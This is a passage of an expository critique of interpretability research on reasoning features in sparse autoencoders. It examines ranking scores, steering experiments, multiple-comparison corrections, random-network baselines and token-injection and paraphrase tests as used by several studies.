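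In practice the three scores may disagree less. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared them, the top 100 features overlapped substantially. One reason could be that a feature had to pass three thresholds before it was ranked, including an AUC of at least 0.6. To meet that threshold, an on-off feature must be active in a share of the reasoning texts at least 20 percentage points higher than its share of the other texts. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so a given operation may appear in few of them. A feature that perfectly detected an operation found in one reasoning text out of ten would fail the AUC threshold and not be ranked.

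Ma and colleagues compared reasoning texts with text from the Pile, a large general collection. The reasoning texts came from either s1K-1.1, a set of hard mathematics problems with worked traces, or a more general set of questions with written-out reasoning. Across their main models and layers, the average $d$ of the top 100 features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. They treat these features as candidates and then test them, for instance by inserting the associated words into ordinary text.

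### Maximum or mean over the tokens

The maximum counts one occurrence of a word as much as ten, which suits a search for brief events. But a longer text has more chances to contain a high activation. A feature that is active at random on one token in a thousand will be active somewhere in about 6 percent of 64-token texts and about 78 percent of 1,500-token texts. If researchers compared full reasoning traces with short answers, this feature would get about the same $d$ as the "wait" detector. The maximum is therefore safe only for texts of equal length, a condition Ma and colleagues meet by cutting both sides to 64 tokens.

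The mean over tokens doesn't grow with length in this way, but it understates brief activations. A single activation of 6 in a 64-token text gives a mean of 0.09, while a feature with an activation of 1 on every token has a mean of 1. The mean therefore favours features for topic, style or format, which are active throughout a text, while the maximum favours features for single words or brief events.

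The choice between maximum and mean affects the three scores differently. In the example, all texts containing "wait" tie at 6 under the maximum, but their means vary with how often the word occurs. This variation adds to the standard deviation and usually lowers $d$. It also breaks the ties in the AUC, in favour of whichever side repeats the word more. With a threshold of zero, the frequency ratio would be the same either way, because a feature that is never negative has a mean above zero exactly when its maximum is above zero. With a higher threshold, a single activation in a long text could exceed it while the text's mean falls below it.

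### ReasonScore: ranking by chosen words

Galichin and colleagues compare moments within reasoning traces, rather than comparing traces with non-reasoning texts, and they use particular words to select those moments. To find the words, they started with OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset that contains reference solutions and DeepSeek-R1 traces for the same problems. They subtracted each word's frequency in the solutions from its frequency in the traces and kept the words with the largest differences. They then removed words that are very common in the Google Books corpus and chose by hand those that linguistic studies or their own reading of traces linked to reasoning. The final ten were "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but" although it was too common to pass the filter, and they counted "but" and "another" only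 when capitalised, because the lowercase forms mostly occur in other contexts.

Preventing the model from writing these words lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3 to 20.0 percent, and on MATH-500 from 93.2 to 86.6 percent. Banning ten random words instead gave 48.6 and 89.4 percent, averaged over ten draws. So the model depends on being able to write these words, or at least something in their place. This result is not yet evidence about any feature.

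The score compares the activations near these words with those everywhere else. Around each occurrence, Galichin and colleagues mark a window that includes the two tokens before it and the three after it, since a feature involved in a change of thought should also be active as the model approaches the word and continues past it. Let $\mu_i(W)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ inside the windows and $\mu_i(O)$ its average outside them. Then

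$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(W)}{\sum_j \mu_j(W)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(O)}{\sum_j \mu_j(O)}$$

Without the factor $H_i^\alpha$, the score would be the feature's share of all activation inside the windows minus its share outside. The totals used to compute these shares are the same for every feature, so the ranking would amount to a difference in means with each side rescaled. Unlike Cohen's $d$, the score doesn't divide by the feature's own variation, so features with large activations have an advantage.

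The factor $H_i$ is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. If $p_i(r)$ is the share that falls in the windows of word $r$,

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

$H_i$ is 1 for a feature that is equally active around all ten words and 0 for one that is active around a single word. Galichin and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.7$. A feature split evenly between two words has $H_i \approx 0.30$, which reduces the window term to about 43 percent of its value. An even split among five words reduces it to about 78 percent.

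This penalty targets word detectors like the one in the example above and should remove some of them, but the windows weaken it. In "But wait, let me check", the token "wait" lies in the windows of "But" and "let me" as well as its own, so a pure "wait" detector gets credit for three words. The penalty also does nothing against a feature for hesitant or connecting words at the start of a sentence, which would get a high score because it detects the whole list.

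### From 65,536 features to 46

They scored the features of their SAE at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces. An average of 86 features were active at each token, and together they accounted for 68.5 percent of the variance in the activations. Anything the model represents in the remaining third could not appear in the ranking. They selected the top 0.3 percent, or 200 features. Scores fell smoothly below this cutoff, which was based partly on how many features people could inspect.

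They then went through all 200 by hand, looking at the passages where each feature was active and the next-token predictions it strengthened. A feature passed if its concept was reliably present when it was active, it was active across varied reasoning tasks, and it affected predictions in a way that corresponded to reasoning. This left 46 features, which they sorted into uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

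This inspection is less informative than it looks because the features were selected by words. Passages around "maybe" and "perhaps" will seem uncertain to a reader, and passages around "Alternatively" will seem exploratory, whatever the feature responds to. The inspection would have been stronger if readers had seen the 200 features mixed with lower-ranked ones, without knowing which were which.

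For a second set of labels, they steered the model with each feature at strengths from −4 to 4 and asked GPT-4o to describe the effect on the output. GPT-4o sorted the features into ten groups, and people reviewed the result. Only five features ended up in the group for other behaviour. But the two methods often gave different names to the same feature:

| Feature | Label from reading passages | GPT-4o's group from steered outputs |
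| --- | --- | --- |
| 61104 | Uncertainty | Semantic elaboration and conceptual depth |
| 25953 | Exploration | Self-correction and backtracking |
| 46691 | Reflection | Edge cases and constraints |
| 4395 | Reflection | Reasoning depth and thoroughness |

Some of these are compatible, since a model that reflects may well check edge cases. But if "uncertainty" and "conceptual depth" can both describe feature 61104, neither label identifies an operation very precisely.

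### The steering results

Galichin and colleagues chose which features to report partly by their performance on MATH-500. They tried ten features at several strengths and settled on a strength of 2, then steered with each of the 46 features on MATH-500. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, most made little difference, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They tested the nine best, plus feature 3942, which shortened the traces, on all three benchmarks. They report results for seven of these ten, using a majority vote over four attempts at each problem. Without steering, the model solved 53.3 percent of AIME 2024, 93.2 percent of MATH-500 and half of GPQA Diamond, which consists of 198 difficult science questions. The table converts their percentages into problems gained or lost through steering, with the change in average trace length, in thousands of tokens, in brackets.

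| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61104 | +4 (−0.4) | +9 (−0.3) | +6 (−0.4) |
| 16441 | +2 (+1.6) | +9 (+0.2) | +8 (+0.4) |
| 25953 | +2 (+0.4) | +5 (+0.3) | +6 (+0.2) |
| 4395 | +1 (+2.3) | +11 (+0.2) | +4 (+0.6) |
| 46691 | +1 (+1.6) | +5 (+0.3) | +8 (+0.1) |
| 16778 | +1 (+1.7) | +4 (+0.8) | +2 (+1.1) |
| 3942 | +1 (−1.3) | −1 (−0.5) | −7 (−1.2) |

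Feature 61104 gives the largest gain of the seven results, raising the AIME 2024 score from 53.3 to 66.7 percent. The competition has 30 problems, so the number solved rises by four, from 16 to 20. Four of the other features raise the number solved by only one. With 30 problems, a score near 53 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The best MATH-500 result is a gain of 11 problems out of 500. Since the same benchmark decided which features to keep, some of that gain probably comes from picking the luckiest of 46. GPQA Diamond is a better test because it played no part in the selection. All six features other than 3942 score higher there than the unsteered model, by between two and eight questions. But all six share one unsteered run as their comparison, so if that run was a little unlucky, all six would look good together. (The unsteered scores also match those in the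 word-ban experiment exactly, although that experiment reports single attempts instead of majority votes. One of the two labels may be wrong.)

Most of the features that raise accuracy also lengthen the traces, which fits the idea that they make the model think more. Feature 61104 is an exception, with the best AIME score but shorter traces than the unsteered model on all three benchmarks. The discussion of claim 4 covers the separate question of what a gain from steering would prove about a feature's role, even if it were measured on thousands of problems.

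### Are the features new in the reasoning model?

DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on reasoning traces. If the features appear only after that training, they are less likely to be simple word detectors, because the base model already has an embedding for "wait".

Galichin and colleagues first trained an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary web text. They then continued its training in two stages, one switching the text to reasoning traces and the other switching the model to the reasoning model, and they tried both orders. They counted an original feature as present if any feature in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

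| Activations used to train the SAE | Share of the 46 features present |
| --- | --- |
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning traces | 60% (text switched first) or 51% (model switched first) |

The 4 percent is the informative entry. The base model was reading the same kind of traces, full of "wait" and "maybe", and its SAE still had almost none of these directions. I would

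 count this as the best evidence in the study that the features contain more than the embeddings of the ten words.

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, though. Even with the right model and the right text, the method failed to find 40 to 49 percent of the features, so a missing match doesn't show that the model lacks the direction. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that further training may also have rotated a direction the base model already had. The table also has no row for ordinary features. If features for French or chemistry, for example, also matched at 4 percent in the base model, we could conclude little about reasoning from the result.

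They did include random features when they looked for matches in other layers of the reasoning model, this time by comparing activations across tokens. In layer 15, 39.5 percent of the 200 ReasonScore features had a close match, compared with 24 percent of 100 random features. The gap was similar or larger in the other layers. Features that persist across layers could carry an ongoing state of the reasoning or the identity of a word, which can also persist in the residual stream.

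### Thousands of features at once

With 65,536 features and a significance threshold of 0.01, about 655 features will pass by chance even if none is related to the contrast. Ma and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For their dictionaries of 16,384 features, this requires a p-value below about $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

Even a small effect can pass this threshold. With $n$ texts per side, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ for a feature with no real effect. With 1,000 texts per side, the standard error is 0.045, so a $d$ of roughly 0.22 passes. The paper's top features are far above this, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

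Chance becomes a serious problem when strict matching leaves few pairs. If the noise is roughly normal, the most extreme of 16,384 irrelevant features will lie about four standard errors from zero. That is a $d$ of 0.18 with 1,000 texts per side, but about 1.3 with 20 per side, which is higher than the average of any top-100 list in Ma and colleagues' main experiments. Strict matching therefore improves the pairs but makes claim 2 harder to establish, unless many pairs remain.

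Held-out pairs can expose features that ranked high by luck. Researchers rank the features on one part of the pairs and recompute the top features' scores on the rest, where the lucky ones fall to around zero. The difference in means also needs to be checked on held-out pairs, because it combines thousands of entries to fit the texts at hand. If all 4,096 entries of an activation varied independently, the difference in means between two random groups of 200 texts would separate those same texts with a $d$ of about 6.4. Real activations vary in far fewer independent ways, so this spurious separation is smaller, but it arises in the same way. Pairs that share a template or a problem should stay on the same side of the split, or the held-out pairs will share the peculiarities of the pairs used for ranking.

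Another check is to shuffle the labels. Researchers toss a coin for each pair to decide which text to label as reasoning, rerun the whole procedure, including the ranking, and record the top score. Repeating this a hundred times shows what top score to expect when the labels carry no information. Using the top score, rather than the score of one particular feature, accounts for the number of features.

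The "wait" detector passes all of these checks. It remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, it scores 2.3 again on held-out pairs, and no shuffling will produce a comparable score. These checks establish that there is a real difference between the two sides, which is that one side contains "wait" more often.

Changing the dataset is a harder test. When Ma and colleagues ranked features separately on their two reasoning datasets, the top-100 lists for the Gemma-3 models had between 11 and 32 features in common. Two random lists of 100 from 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't accidental. But most of the top features for mathematical reasoning are not on the list for general reasoning. Even the shared features may not be about reasoning, since both rankings compared reasoning text with the Pile, and a feature for anything that both datasets contain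 and the Pile lacks would rank higher in both lists.

### The same model, a different dictionary

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but it depends on the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on one of the feedforward networks in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the ReLU function and a sparsity penalty, the type that Galichin and colleagues use, were more stable than those that keep only the $k$ largest weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

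Whether this matters for a reasoning feature depends on which features are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. If a contrast turns up an unstable feature, there is therefore reason to suspect that it responds to surface form rather than reasoning. A stable feature can have the same problem, because "wait" is common in reasoning traces and a detector for it may well reappear in every SAE.

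Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a reproducible structure. Suppose the model represents something in a three-dimensional space inside the residual stream. One SAE may describe that space with three directions at right angles. Another may include the direction midway between those three, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. By the 0.7 criterion that Galichin and colleagues use, this feature would count as missing from the first dictionary, even though both dictionaries cover the same space. For an operation that occupies several dimensions, it would be safer to report the space they span than a feature number.

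This means training at least one more SAE, repeating the ranking, and checking whether the top features from each SAE point in the same direction or span the same space. A difference in means doesn't need this check, since the same pairs always give the same direction, but all the confounds are mixed into that direction.

### Features from untrained networks

All of these checks assume that the network has learned something worth finding. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each of 100 features per SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of when the feature was active, then used it to judge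 whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in new examples.

In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. They failed only in a control condition where every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. However, the trained models' features became less tied to specific tokens in later layers, while the random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

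A feature like the "wait" detector can score highly on a contrast even in a network that cannot reason. A random network gives "wait" the same embedding each time it occurs, and its random layers preserve much of that information. An SAE trained on this network's activations could easily contain a feature for "wait", and that feature would get the same $d$ of 2.3 on the example texts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is a general problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found statistically significant responses in the salmon's brain because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained BERT language model. Many components of the model's activations on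 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05.

A correction for multiple comparisons would remove that example, as the paper notes. The difficult cases are effects that are clearly larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. The proposed remedy is to make the random network the standard of comparison. Researchers choose a statistic $T$, such as the top $d$ in a ranking, and compute it for the real model. They then apply the identical method to $B$ randomised versions and calculate

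$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the randomised versions that do at least as well as the real model. Twenty versions are enough for a p-value just under 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from activations. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but on no layer did they significantly outperform probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the tokens and random layers pass it on. The test isolates what the trained layers add. They do sometimes add something, as when the task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names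 and the final layers of a small Pythia model clearly outperformed versions with trained embeddings and random layers.

The choice of random version determines what a positive result means. Shuffled labels test whether the two sides differ at all. Random layers on top of trained embeddings test whether the difference goes beyond what the words alone provide. Partly trained models can show when in training a feature appears, and the comparison with base Llama is one such test. The paper also recommends repeating an analysis with different seeds and datasets and reporting how much the result varies. If several explanations fit equally well, it advises reporting all of them, because more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

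The test with random layers takes little compute for a difference in means, since each random version only has to process the texts once. It takes much more for SAE features, because each random network needs its own dictionary, and training twenty dictionaries would take twenty times as much compute as training the original. Even one random network would be informative. If its best feature separates the reasoning texts from the others as well as the trained model's best feature does, the top-ranked feature reflects a difference that could have been detected from the words alone.

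## Does the feature follow the reasoning or the wording?

Claim 3 is that the feature follows the operation and not something that accompanies it. A high score on a contrast can't establish this, since the invented "wait" detector outscored a perfect backtracking feature on two of three measures. Researchers have to change the text so that the words appear without the operation, or the operation without the words. Ma and colleagues did this with features from six language models in a 2026 study at the machine learning conference ICML. They inserted reasoning words into ordinary text and had reasoning rewritten in other words. None of the features that went through both tests behaved as Ma and colleagues think a reasoning feature should.

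### Three criteria

In their definition, a feature is a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, across varied subjects, and much less active on other text.
2. **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
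3. **Semantic invariance:** its activation hardly changes when a paraphrase alters the vocabulary, tone or style but keeps the logical content.

Reasoning here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning, among other things.

Reasoning specificity requires more than claim 3. A feature for backtracking would fail this condition because it would be inactive on a proof that involves no backtracking. A model might well have separate features for carrying a digit, comparing two dates and abandoning an approach, and none for reasoning in general. The conditions on phrases and paraphrases don't have this problem, because they apply equally well to a feature for a single operation.

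### Why a sparse dictionary might favour wording

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. They model an activation from reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\sum_{i=2}^{k} \xi_i\, v_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that is always present with strength $a$. The other $k-1$ directions represent what varies between pieces of reasoning. Each $\xi_i$ is a random number with mean zero, and the scaling keeps the expected squared length of the varied part at $b^2$ for any $k$. The dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, which have unit length and are at right angles to each other.

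With directions at right angles, the sparsity penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off every component and removes any shorter than that, so the cue keeps a weight of $a - \lambda/2$. For the weights $z_i$ on the varied directions, the theorem gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that the cue and the varied part are equally large and the cue keeps a weight of 0.9. If the varied part is spread over 10 directions, a typical component is about 0.32, and some 59 percent of the squared length survives the penalty. Over 1,000 directions a typical component is only 0.03, and less than 0.2 percent survives.

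SAEs that keep the $K$ largest weights have a similar bias. The share of the varied part they can capture is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\Big(2\ln\big(2(k-1)\big) + 2\Big)$$

With $K = 20$, that is about 34 percent for 1,000 directions and 4 percent for 10,000.

The model is heavily idealised. Real dictionaries are learned, and their directions are not at right angles. Real reasoning probably isn't spread evenly over all its directions, because additions and comparisons recur. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is not a full account of how SAEs train.

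A more basic limit is that the algebra doesn't require $v_1$ to represent a word. If a model marked backtracking with one stable direction, $v_1$ could be that direction, and it would survive the penalty as well as "wait" does. The theorem therefore explains how wording could displace reasoning in a dictionary if reasoning has no stable direction. Whether it has one is an empirical question. If it doesn't, much of what the model represents about its reasoning should end up in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, where researchers could look for it.

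### Inserting words into ordinary text

The candidates were the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$ between reasoning texts and the Pile. Ma and colleagues chose middle and later layers because features there depend less on particular words. Even so, for 30 to 78 percent of the candidates in each list, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's activation.

For each candidate they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, along with the most activating two-token and three-token phrases. They inserted these into 500 passages from the Pile and compared the passages with 500 others that they had left alone. They tried eight ways of inserting the material. In the simplest, three tokens went at the start of a 64-token passage. Others scattered the tokens through the passage, swapped them for existing words, or inserted whole phrases. The way that raised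 the feature most decided its class:

| Class | Effect of the best insertion | Candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 614 |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 167 |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 255 |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 364 |

The counts are totals over the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset with 100 candidate features. A feature that is a candidate for both datasets counts twice. Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates reacted to the inserted words, including the weakly token-driven ones, and 23 to 66 percent showed large effects.

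The study has 22 configurations. Six cover Llama-3.1-8B and two older Gemma models, and two repeat one Gemma-3 configuration but rank candidates by AUC or frequency ratio. Across all 22, the share of candidates that reacted ranges from 43 to 96 percent. The older Gemma models are the exception, since at most 8 percent of their candidates showed a large effect.

In Gemma-3-4B at layer 27, the most effective insertion of a few words into ordinary text raised the average candidate feature's activation more than real mathematics traces did ($d$ of 1.47 against 0.89). In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the traces had the larger effect (0.84 against 0.54). For this configuration, Ma and colleagues report average activations of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and they describe the last two as equal. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the altered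 passages were still well below the reasoning text.

Luck explains little of this. Picking the best of eight insertions favours large values, but with 500 passages per side the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so an unaffected feature would rarely reach even 0.2. The comparison with untouched passages is weaker, because three stray words at the start make any passage odd. Adding three random words to the start of the comparison passages would have shown how much of the effect comes from that oddness. This weakness matters mostly for the weakly token-driven class.

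A feature could also react to "wait" and still carry information about backtracking. In ordinary prose, the word is some evidence that a correction is coming, so a feature for "a correction is under way" might activate slightly more when "wait" appears. Token injection shows that the words are enough to raise the feature's activation, but a paraphrase is needed to test whether the feature stays inactive when the model backtracks in other words.

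### Counterexamples from a language model

The test with inserted words did not rule out the 364 context-dependent candidates. Ma and colleagues selected up to 20 of these from each configuration, 248 in total, and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to prove that they were not reasoning features.

Gemini received the feature's most activating tokens and phrases, some reasoning texts on which it was strongly active, and its activation at every token of those texts. Gemini proposed what the feature might be detecting. Then it wrote five non-reasoning texts that fit this pattern, and five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning texts that avoided the pattern but were meant to keep the reasoning. The model under study processed all ten. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if the feature exceeded half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted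 as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5 percent of that highest activation. The procedure stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict.

An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, had a looser rule for false negatives, which let the language model write any reasoning text that avoided the pattern. A feature for subtraction would fail that test for staying inactive on an argument about triangles. Starting from the feature's own top texts is much fairer to features for a single operation.

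Gemini judged none of the 248 features genuine and was highly confident that 236 were confounds. Seven of the 12 less certain cases came from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the only reasoning model in the study. There were no genuine features among another 117 from Llama-3.1-8B and the older Gemma models either. Counterexamples were usually easy to find. Of the 153 features whose round counts are listed in an appendix, three quarters needed at most two rounds, though three used all ten.

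Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is an example of a clear failure. It ranked among the top 100 features for the general reasoning dataset, and it activates most strongly on the openings of worked arithmetic problems.

| Text | Reasoning? | Feature 4010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "First, I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses" | Yes | Strongly active |
| "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." | No | Equally active, at about 677 |
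| "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and so on, up to a total of 9 | Yes | Below 5 percent of its maximum |

Feature 4010 is active on the "I" of "First, I need to". It is inactive on the paraphrase, which performs the same addition with the same numbers, so it responds to the phrase rather than the addition. It passed the token injection test only because the longest phrase injected had three tokens, and this one has five, counting the comma. The label "context-dependent" therefore overstates what the test shows, since the class includes detectors for any phrase too long to have been inserted.

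### How much the verdicts can bear

Ma and colleagues print the counterexamples for 20 features, so readers can check Gemini's judgement, and some of its texts are doubtful. Feature 4510 is said to be active on infinitives of purpose and necessity. In one of its supposed non-reasoning texts, someone in hiding thinks, "To stay alive, I need to reach the ventilation shaft in the ceiling", and then works out how to open the grate. That is planning towards a goal, and the paper's list of what counts as reasoning includes deliberative planning. In a text for feature 14872, someone works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is a small inference from evidence.

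Some paraphrases have the opposite fault of removing the reasoning. Feature 491 is active where a reasoning trace contains deliberation about which aspects of AI ethics to consider. The paraphrase of that passage only asserts that ethical risks are "most prominent in the data collection phase". A genuine feature for planning an answer should therefore be inactive on the paraphrase, even though the topic is the same.

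The activation thresholds are objective, since they are applied to activations measured in the model under study. Whether a text contains reasoning depends on Gemini, which also writes the text, proposes the pattern and gives the verdict. People who don't know the activations could label the texts instead. A positive control would help even more, but the study doesn't include one. If the procedure also rejected features whose meaning is not in dispute, such as one for text about chess, then the result of zero out of 248 would be stronger evidence about the procedure than about reasoning.

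Three choices in the design also affect which features were up for testing at all.

The non-reasoning text comes from the Pile, which differs from worked solutions in nearly every way, so the ranking will be full of features for style and genre. A closely matched contrast might produce better candidates.

The study cuts each trace at 64 tokens, which leaves little more than the opening, where the problem is restated and a plan is given. More than half of the 20 printed features respond to first-person planning phrases such as "I need to", which fill these openings. Backtracking and checking mostly come later, so the study has hardly tested the operations that interest researchers most.

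Finally, the models read the traces rather than writing them. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics traces. When Gemma-3 reads "17 divided by 2 is 8.5", the text supplies the result right after "is". Gemma may or may not do the division before reaching it, but the wording is present either way. A feature that is active only during the division could therefore look useless in this setting.

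These objections weaken what can be concluded from "none of 248", but they give little reason to think the individual features track reasoning. Feature 4010 would still be a phrase detector if the texts had been longer. Ma and colleagues establish that ranking features by a contrast between reasoning traces and general text mostly returns features for wording, and they limit their conclusion in much the same way. The results don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or reasoning information that is spread over many features or stored nonlinearly. If 30 features each became slightly more active whenever the model backtracked, each could fail the tests while a classifier using all 30 passed.

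### The ReasonScore features

The study by Ma and colleagues doesn't settle the status of the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected with ReasonScore, although it covers the same reasoning model, layer and dictionary of 65,536 features. Ma and colleagues ranked the dictionary's features by Cohen's $d$ against the Pile. In their appendix on other ranking scores, they tested only the AUC and the frequency ratio, on a Gemma model. They don't report how many of the 46 features, if any, were among their candidates.

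On this dictionary, 77 percent of the candidates from the mathematics traces and 59 percent of those from the general dataset reacted to inserted words. This is a reason to suspect that the ReasonScore features do too, since their selection started from a list of words, but the figures do not cover those features. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by inserting "wait", "maybe" and the other eight words into ordinary text, and then paraphrasing the passages on which each of the 46 features is most active.

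### The steering check

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features, at twice each feature's highest activation. The abstract of the January version summarises the outcome as "minimal changes or slight degradations". The numbers are less mild:

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
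| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Feature 578 fits the description. Steered with feature 0, the model solved three of the 30 AIME problems instead of eight, and with feature 1053 it answered about 27 of the 198 GPQA questions correctly instead of 75. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give about 25 percent, so scores of 13.6 and 20.2 percent suggest that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer.

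A drop like this doesn't show that the features carry reasoning, because steering strongly in an unrelated direction might cause the same drop. It also doesn't suggest that they are by-products with no effect. Ma and colleagues put little weight on steering, citing an experiment in which replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with the word "wait" considerably raised accuracy on competition problems. A feature that only makes that word more likely could therefore improve accuracy too.

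### Thinking and direct answers

Another way to hold the subject matter fixed is to have one model solve the same problems with and without a reasoning trace. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* does this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In thinking mode, the model writes its trace as usual. In direct mode, the researchers force the trace block to stay empty, so the model goes straight to the solution. The test problems come from mathematics competitions and fall into three levels of difficulty.

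The comparison between modes is less direct than the set-up suggests. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each mode, both on layer 13, and studied the 20 features with the highest total activation in each, not those whose activation differed most between modes. Feature 4416, the most active in thinking mode, and feature 10770, the most active in direct mode, come from different SAEs, so a direction much like 4416 could be equally active in direct mode under another number. *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which contrasts direct with step-by-step prompts, avoids this problem by passing the activations for both kinds of prompt through one existing SAE.

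The study labels feature 4416 a "reasoning monitor" because it is active on passages like "Wait, let's see" and on intermediate calculations, and it labels 10770 a formatter because it is active on LaTeX, the notation for typeset formulas. It also sorts the tokens that activate the top 20 features into categories. On the easiest problems, words such as "therefore", "first" and "solve" made up 6.1 percent of these tokens in thinking mode and 2.9 percent in direct mode. On the middle level, the figures were 5.5 and 5.3 percent. Traces contain more such words than bare solutions do, so even features that were active on random tokens would show a gap. The table doesn't give the share of these words in the texts, so it can't show whether the features are more active on them than on other words.

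The findings on syntax come from an intervention. The researchers suppressed each of the three most active features while the model was writing its trace, and measured how the output changed:

| Change in the output | 28634 | 4416 | 8893 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words like "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX expressions, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
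| Outputs that still give a boxed final answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Different words as a share of all words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* concludes that reasoning and formal notation share representations, because suppressing a reasoning feature also destroys the LaTeX. If that were right, it would complicate claim 3, because we could not expect any feature to follow the reasoning and ignore the form.

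A simpler explanation is that the model got stuck in a loop. That would explain why the outputs became roughly two to five and a half times as long and much more repetitive. A model that never finishes its trace never reaches the boxed answer, and a loop of ordinary sentences contains few formulas. The share of different words falls as any text gets longer, so length alone accounts for part of that drop. The study suppressed no other features for comparison and reports no accuracy, so its results can't distinguish a link between reasoning and notation from general damage to the model. Suppressing 4416 reduced the "wait" words, which is expected if its label is right but also if the feature only detects those words.

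### Crossing wording with reasoning

Most of these problems go back to texts in which wording and reasoning vary together. A crossed design varies them separately, so that each operation appears with and without its usual words, and the words appear with and without the operation. For backtracking, one set of four could look like this:

| | With "Wait" | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backtracks | "17 × 24 is 398. Wait, it is 408. Ann adds 12, so the bill is 420." | "17 × 24 is 398. That is 10 too low, so it is 408. Ann adds 12, so the bill is 420." |
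| Does not backtrack | "17 × 24 is 398. 'Wait,' Ann calls. She adds 12, so the bill is 410." | "17 × 24 is 398. Then Ann arrives. She adds 12, so the bill is 410." |

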